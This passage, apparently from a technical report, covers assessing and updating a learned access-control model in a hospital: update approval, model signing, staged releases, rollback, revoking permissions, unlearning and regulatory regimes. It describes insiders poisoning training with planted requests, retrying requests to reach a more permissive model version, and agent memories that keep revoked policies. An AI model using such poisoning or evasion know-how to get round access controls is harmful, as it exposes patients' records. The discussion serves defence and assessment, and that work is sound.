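One objection is that real rules are often so broad that a limit based on them protects very little. Suppose the hospital lets every doctor open all 500,000 records because any patient might arrive in an emergency. A doctor who needs 40 records would then have access to 12,500 times as many. The learned component would do almost all the restricting, so tampering with it would be almost as harmful as tampering with a model that grants access.

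The objection is right if the rules allow far more than people need, reading a single extra record can do serious harm, and no other fixed rule limits what people can do with their access. The assessor can check the first condition by dividing the number of records each user may open by the number they opened in the past three months. This ratio will overstate the excess for people such as the on-call anaesthetist, who may need the records of patients nobody could predict.

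Even broad rules can forbid exporting records, deleting them or changing permissions. They can also limit how many different records each person may open in a shift. With a limit of 60, a nurse with access to 400 records would need seven shifts to read them all, and a doctor with access to 500,000 would need more than 8,000. Such a limit is good protection against bulk theft, but it doesn't stop the doctor from opening a famous patient's record first.

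The limit can differ between users. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of two clients using the same trading model. One client's policy forbids the model to place orders, while the other's allows simulated trades up to a certain value if a person confirms them. The hospital could likewise use one learned component for both emergency doctors and ward staff, keeping broad access for the doctors and setting much narrower limits for the ward staff.

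A model can help narrow the rules by flagging permissions that nobody seems to need, which an administrator can then review and remove. Someone still has to decide where the limit belongs, which Zou and colleagues regard as an open problem. Signatures don't solve it, because if the first limit is too broad, everyone further down the chain inherits it. If the hospital can neither narrow its rules nor add other fixed limits, the assessor should treat the refuse-only component as if it granted access and test it just as strictly.

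## Controlling updates and deciding when to assess again

Wherever the designer puts the component, nightly retraining soon makes the assessor's report out of date. The hospital can fix this without giving up learning by using the day's requests to train a candidate model that does not control access. Hospital administrators then decide whether to install it.

### The update procedure

| Step | What it prevents | What it misses |
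|---|---|---|
| Store requests and labels without training the running model on them | Today's requests changing tomorrow's decisions before anyone has looked | Planted or mistaken records that get past data screening |
| Train a candidate on an isolated machine, recording the data, code, settings and random numbers | Edits to the weights that nobody can trace | Faults in the training rule, which repeat exactly |
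| Compare the candidate with the running version, and test it with planted requests | Unwanted changes to the decisions tested | Changes to other decisions, and faults that both versions share |
| Have a second administrator approve the changes | One careless or dishonest administrator acting alone | Collusion, and anything neither of them can see |
| Sign the approved files | Someone swapping a file between approval and use | Bad behaviour already in the weights |
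| Release the new version in stages | An obvious fault reaching the whole hospital | Wrong grants, which people seldom report |
| Keep the old version | A long disruption after a bad release | Disclosures that have already happened |

A system that decides first and learns afterwards still needs controls on its updates. The monitor that Lin and colleagues built finishes each decision before it learns from the request, so no request can influence its own result. But it commits each change automatically, so the next request may already get a different answer. The monitor also records which version of its stored permissions it used. The hospital should keep the same kind of record, because otherwise nobody could reconstruct a disputed decision after several updates.

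The approval should also identify the weights by checksum and list the decisions that changed in the comparison, with a reason for each group of changes. With those weights installed, the mechanism passes the strict test until the next release. A clerk could still have planted requests that caused a change the comparison did not reveal, which would be tampering even though two administrators had approved the release.

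A second administrator cannot read the weights of a neural network, but may be able to read a simpler model that approximates it. In the dissertation *Towards Machine Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi (2022) trained a decision tree to imitate the network from Deep Learning Based Access Control, using 8,772 samples and at most eight levels of questions. The tree expressed one decision to grant access as a rule with conditions on six metadata fields, which an administrator could check against the written policy. Because the tree only approximates the network, the network may behave in ways the tree does not show.

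*Secure Formal Raising* (2026) describes a stricter form of approval. Every update is a proposal, and a fixed program checks the proposer's role, the source's trustworthiness and the version number. In one scenario, an outsider whose identity is known proposes a well-formed replacement policy. The program blocks it because the outsider has no authority to change the policy and the source is untrusted. Either failure is enough to block the update, however persuasive its content. If the program can't determine whether a source is trustworthy, it blocks the update and requests a review.

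The program checks an approved proposal again at installation, because the system may have changed since the approval. The hospital needs this check too. Suppose two teams each train a candidate from version 12, and administrators approve both. Once the first candidate is running as version 13, the second candidate's comparison with version 12 no longer shows what installing it would change.

### What a signature proves

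To sign a model, an operator computes a checksum of its files and signs the checksum with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three claims that a signature can support:

- this is the model that A released;
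- A made it by this process from these inputs;
- A found that it has this property, such as a certain test score.

In each case, the signature proves that A made the claim, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe A. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the hospital signed the weights that Bob's four requests produced, the signature would be valid, but the model would still let Carl read the record on Ann's ward.

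CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication, and checking the signature immediately before loading the model into memory. Every retrained or otherwise altered model needs a new signature. CoSAI also recommends one signed list covering all of a model's files. The hospital should include the threshold in this list.

Free signing tools exist, including one from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that handles models of any format and size. Checking the signatures is less common. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but that operators have to set up signature checking on their own servers. An assessor can test whether a server checks signatures by changing one byte of a signed file on an isolated copy of the system and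 seeing whether the service still starts.

The signed model may also differ from the one in use, because operators often quantise models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild its file exactly, mainly because none described the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings.

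This does not mean that anyone had tampered with the files. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could rebuild none of the files they wanted from the published information. After supplying two missing details, one of them a compiler setting for arithmetic, they rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on a common type of processor. They also tried a statistical check for tampering, which looked for differences larger than harmless rounding would cause, but it missed a targeted edit.

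The hospital should assess and sign the exact file that will run, after any quantisation. It should also record the build in enough detail for a second person to repeat it. An exact rebuild shows that nobody altered the file during conversion, but it also reproduces any fault in the original weights.

### Releasing in stages and going back

Before the candidate decides any real requests, the hospital can run it beside the current version for a day and record where their decisions differ. If the candidate would grant 400 requests that the current version refuses, one reviewer can check them all in about seven hours. The staged release then tests for problems that appear only in real use, such as delays and staff who can't get the records they need. It is a poor test for wrong grants because people rarely complain about them.

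The hospital should stage the release by ward or by person. If it instead sent a random 1 per cent of requests to the candidate version, a clerk whom the current version refused could keep asking until a request reached the candidate. 69 attempts would give the clerk an even chance of reaching it at least once, so the clerk could in effect use whichever version was more permissive.

Restoring an old version can also restore outdated access rules. Suppose a privacy rule that takes effect in March bars ward staff from reading psychiatric notes, and a fault in April's model forces the hospital to restore February's. If the restored files include February's written rules, ward staff can read the notes again. For agents with memories, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing whether the restored state matches the old one with current deletions and access rules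 applied. The hospital should likewise restore only the weights, keep the written rules current, and rerun the replay set against the current policy.

A language model's memory is harder to restore because withdrawn rules can survive in it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested memory systems on eight scenarios in which an old policy permitted a harmful action and its replacement forbade it. By default, one product returned the revoked policy without indicating that it was no longer in force. Another is documented as updating its memory in place, but did so in only some of the scenarios. Deleting the original record may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that an operator also has to find the summaries, rules, stored plans and skills that the agent derived from it.

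### Changing one permission

An administrator can stop Carl from opening a record by deleting one entry from an access list, but a learned model has no such entry. *Administration of Machine Learning Based Access Control* (2022), a conference paper by Nobi, Krishnan, Huang and Sandhu, addresses this problem and also appears as a chapter in Nobi's dissertation. Nobi describes it as the first work on administering such a system. The administrator submits the desired change as a task, such as revoking Alice's access to a service. A program called the admin engine then produces an updated model from the current model and the data about users and resources.

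Nobi tried this with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and with the neural network ResNet. The two strategies were retraining and sequential learning, which continues training the existing model on the new task. Sequential learning can make the model forget older permissions, so Nobi tested the neural network with and without replay data, meaning old examples mixed in with the new ones. Nobi found that the neural network captured changes more efficiently than the random forest.

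Correcting one score in the hospital's small model can have side effects. After Bob's four requests, w₂ is 0.359, and Carl's night-shift request for a record on another ward scores just above the threshold of 0.35. An administrator adds Carl's request to the training data with a correct score of 0. Each time the program trains on this example, it lowers w₂ by a tenth. This also lowers the on-call anaesthetist's score, which is w₂ + w₃, with w₃ at 0.1.

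| Times trained on the revocation | Carl's score | Anaesthetist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359, grant | 0.459, grant |
| 1 | 0.323, refuse | 0.423, grant |
| 3 | 0.262, refuse | 0.362, grant |
| 4 | 0.236, refuse | 0.336, refuse |

One repetition of Carl's example is enough to revoke his access, but an administrator who uses four to make sure also withdraws the anaesthetist's. Replay data can prevent this. If the program follows each copy of Carl's example with one of the anaesthetist's, whose correct score is 1, Carl scores 0.343 and the anaesthetist 0.808 after ten rounds. But Carl's score stays above the threshold through the first nine rounds, so stopping early would leave his access in place.

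Training cannot make the model score Carl and Bob differently, because its only inputs are ward, shift and on-call status, and the two men have the same values for all three. To revoke only Carl's access, the administrator would need to give the model another input. Changing Carl's recorded ward or shift would change his score, but it would make the record false and could affect other decisions that depend on it.

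For an urgent revocation, the administrator should add a written rule that refuses the request whatever the model's score. The rule takes effect at once and changes nothing else, provided someone has checked it for the mistakes Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found in hand-written refusals. The training data for the next release can include the revocation. The administrator should remove the rule only after confirming that the new model refuses the request without it.

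### Unlearning

Machine unlearning can also reverse a permission by removing the effect of the examples that taught it, without retraining the whole model. Its original purpose was to satisfy the legal "right to be forgotten", although *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) notes doubts about whether it can do so.

Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen applied unlearning to access control in *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning* (2023). In a 2025 follow-up, *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration*, they examined exact and approximate unlearning on real-world data. They report that unlearning worked for reverting earlier policies and for correcting vulnerabilities that appear during a model's life.

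Exact unlearning produces a model that could have come from training without the removed examples. One common method splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so that removing an example means retraining only one model. If the hospital used thirty parts, one for each day of the month, it could remove Bob's four requests by retraining a thirtieth of the system. But 100 records scattered at random over the month would fall in 29 of the 30 parts on average, so removing them would mean retraining almost the whole system.

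Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights directly, which is faster but leaves some trace of the removed data. A certified method limits this trace. In the simplest version of the guarantee, for any behaviour a model might show,

chance after unlearning ≤ e^ε × chance after retraining without the data

where the chance comes from randomness in training, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.1, if a retrained model would have a 1 per cent chance of granting some forbidden request, the adjusted model's chance is at most about 1.1 per cent.

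The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, which may itself be wrong. If other night staff made requests like Bob's, a model retrained without Bob's data would still let Carl in, and so would a perfectly unlearned one. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether the model now follows the policy. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) finds a similar mismatch in generative AI between what the technical methods do and what people hope they will achieve for law and policy. An operator also has to know which examples to remove, which is difficult when a poisoner's requests look like everyone else's. An unlearned model should go through the same comparison and approval as any other candidate.

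*Optimizing Machine Learning Based Access Control Administration Through Data Distillation* (2025) applies distillation, which condenses a training set into a smaller one, to administration. The 2025 edition of *Machine Learning in Access Control* still lists administration among the field's limitations.

### How old an assessed model gets

Suppose a full assessment takes five days and the hospital replaces the model's weights every night. If the assessor starts with Tuesday's weights and finishes on Saturday, the hospital will have replaced them four times. If each version is assessed only after release, the hospital will always be running a version that has not been fully assessed.

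The hospital can instead release a version only after the assessor has passed it. If an assessment takes A days and P days pass between releases, the newest training data is A days old on the day of release and A + P days old just before the next one. With A = 5:

| Days between releases | Age of the newest training data | Assessments under way at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 6 days | 5 |
| 5 | 5 to 10 days | 1 |
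| 30 | 5 to 35 days | 1, for five days a month |

Daily releases are possible in principle, but they need five assessment teams. They are also fragile, because each team must compare its candidate with one that another team is still assessing. If Wednesday's candidate fails, the comparisons for the next four days' candidates lose their baseline. Monthly releases are much easier to manage, but decisions may rest on data up to 35 days old.

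The 35-day limit applies only to what the model has learned. The hospital still looks up a nurse's ward and shift when she makes a request, and written rules can change the same day. Old weights do the most harm when the pattern of requests changes. In the earlier example of merged wards, the model's mistakes rose from about 1,500 to 5,900 a day. If the merger happened just after the monthly data collection closed, the next model to learn from it would arrive 35 days later, after about 154,000 extra mistakes. An unscheduled release, with five days of new data and five of assessment, would reduce this to about 44,000. The hospital should therefore update the model monthly, with a rule for releasing early if the share of unfamiliar combinations in new traffic is too high or wrong refusals increase.

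### How formal regimes treat change after approval

Several certification and legal regimes have had to decide when an approval stops applying to a product that changes.

The Orange Book, which is no longer in force, required configuration management from class B2 upward. Developers had to control changes to the design documents, source code, running code and tests. They also needed tools to compare each new version with the previous one and confirm that only the intended changes had been made. This works for source code, where a reviewer can read the altered lines. Retraining can alter every weight at once, so reviewers have to compare the two versions' decisions instead.

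The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book for evaluating security products, has a procedure called assurance continuity, in which the developer analyses the effect of each change. If the effect on security is minor, the certification body extends the certificate to the new version. If it is major, evaluators examine the product again. In a learned mechanism, the size of an edit is a poor indicator of whether its effect is minor or major. Lowering the hospital's threshold from 0.35 to 0.30 changes only one number but could open thousands of records. A month's retraining could change every weight without altering any decisions.

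The EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

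Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) states that the amended Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026, and Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that they mainly provided extra time. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the deadline for most stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. In a later article, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), Mills adds that an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a system it bought in a way that makes its use high-risk. A hospital that retrained a vendor's model could take on these duties if the model's use counted as high-risk.

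The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the guidance on AI-enabled devices that it finalised in December 2024, the plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

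Aviation guidance is more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models frozen at approval and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and those still learning, and begins with the first.

Control CM-3 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to review proposed changes, consider their effect on security before approving them, and keep records. The catalogue has no special rule for learning systems, but CM-3 is in its moderate baseline, which is the starting point for the draft outline for AI.

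| Regime | Change allowed without a full new assessment | Does it cover the hospital's access control? |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Changes that could not affect the integrity of the protection mechanisms | It would have, but it is no longer in force |
| Common Criteria | Minor changes, after an analysis of their effects | Only if the product has a certificate |
| EU AI Act | Changes that the provider planned and documented, including learning in use | Probably not |
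| FDA plans | Changes within the authorised plan | Only if it is part of a medical device |
| EASA concept paper | No learning in operation | No |
| NIST CM-3 | Changes the organisation has reviewed and approved | Yes for US federal systems; otherwise by choice |

The EU entry is uncertain because the Act defines high-risk uses by purpose, and its list does not include deciding which employee may open a file. If the hospital also used the model's scores to monitor staff behaviour, the system might fall under the list's employment heading.

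Under all these regimes, an approval covers the version that someone examined and any changes whose limits and tests the approver accepted beforehand. Any other change needs a new assessment. The EU Act allows a system that is still learning to qualify through changes accepted beforehand, while EASA's paper does not address this.

The hospital could write such a plan for its small model by limiting each weight to a range. If w₁ must stay between 0.45 and 0.60, w₂ between 0.25 and 0.34, and w₃ between 0.10 and 0.20, an assessor can check the extremes once and approve all future nightly training in advance. Own-ward requests always score at least 0.45, ordinary night-shift requests for other wards never exceed 0.34, and the anaesthetist's never fall below 0.35. But these limits also prevent training from changing any decision, so there would be no reason to continue it. In a larger model, a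 useful plan would fix the decisions that matter most, such as those about sensitive records, and let the rest vary within a tested bound. Proving that those decisions cannot change is much harder for a neural network than for a model with three weights.

### Which changes need a new assessment

The assessor should agree on the triggers with the hospital before approving the first version, while nobody is under pressure to get a release out. The table is a reasonable starting point.

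| What changed | What to assess again |
|---|---|
| Weights only, from the approved training rule on schedule | The comparison, the planted requests and the approval |
| Training rule, source of labels or input fields | The list of write paths, then all the tests of the model |
| Threshold, prompt or written rules | The whole replay set, all sensitive records and the fixed outer limit |
| A new memory, tool or write permission | Every route from what the component writes to a later decision |
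| The component's position, such as from refusing to granting | Everything |
| A supplier's model | All the tests of the model, because the hospital cannot inspect how the supplier trained it |
| Wards, staff or privacy rules, with the same weights | A fresh sample of decisions, against the current policy |
| Nothing known, but someone finds an unexplained wrong grant | Everything, after restoring the last version that refuses the request |

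Because small approved changes add up, the hospital should also compare each candidate with the last version that had a full assessment. It should order another full assessment when the two differ on more than a set share of decisions, say 0.5 per cent. If every monthly release changed a further 0.1 per cent of decisions, the sixth would exceed that limit.
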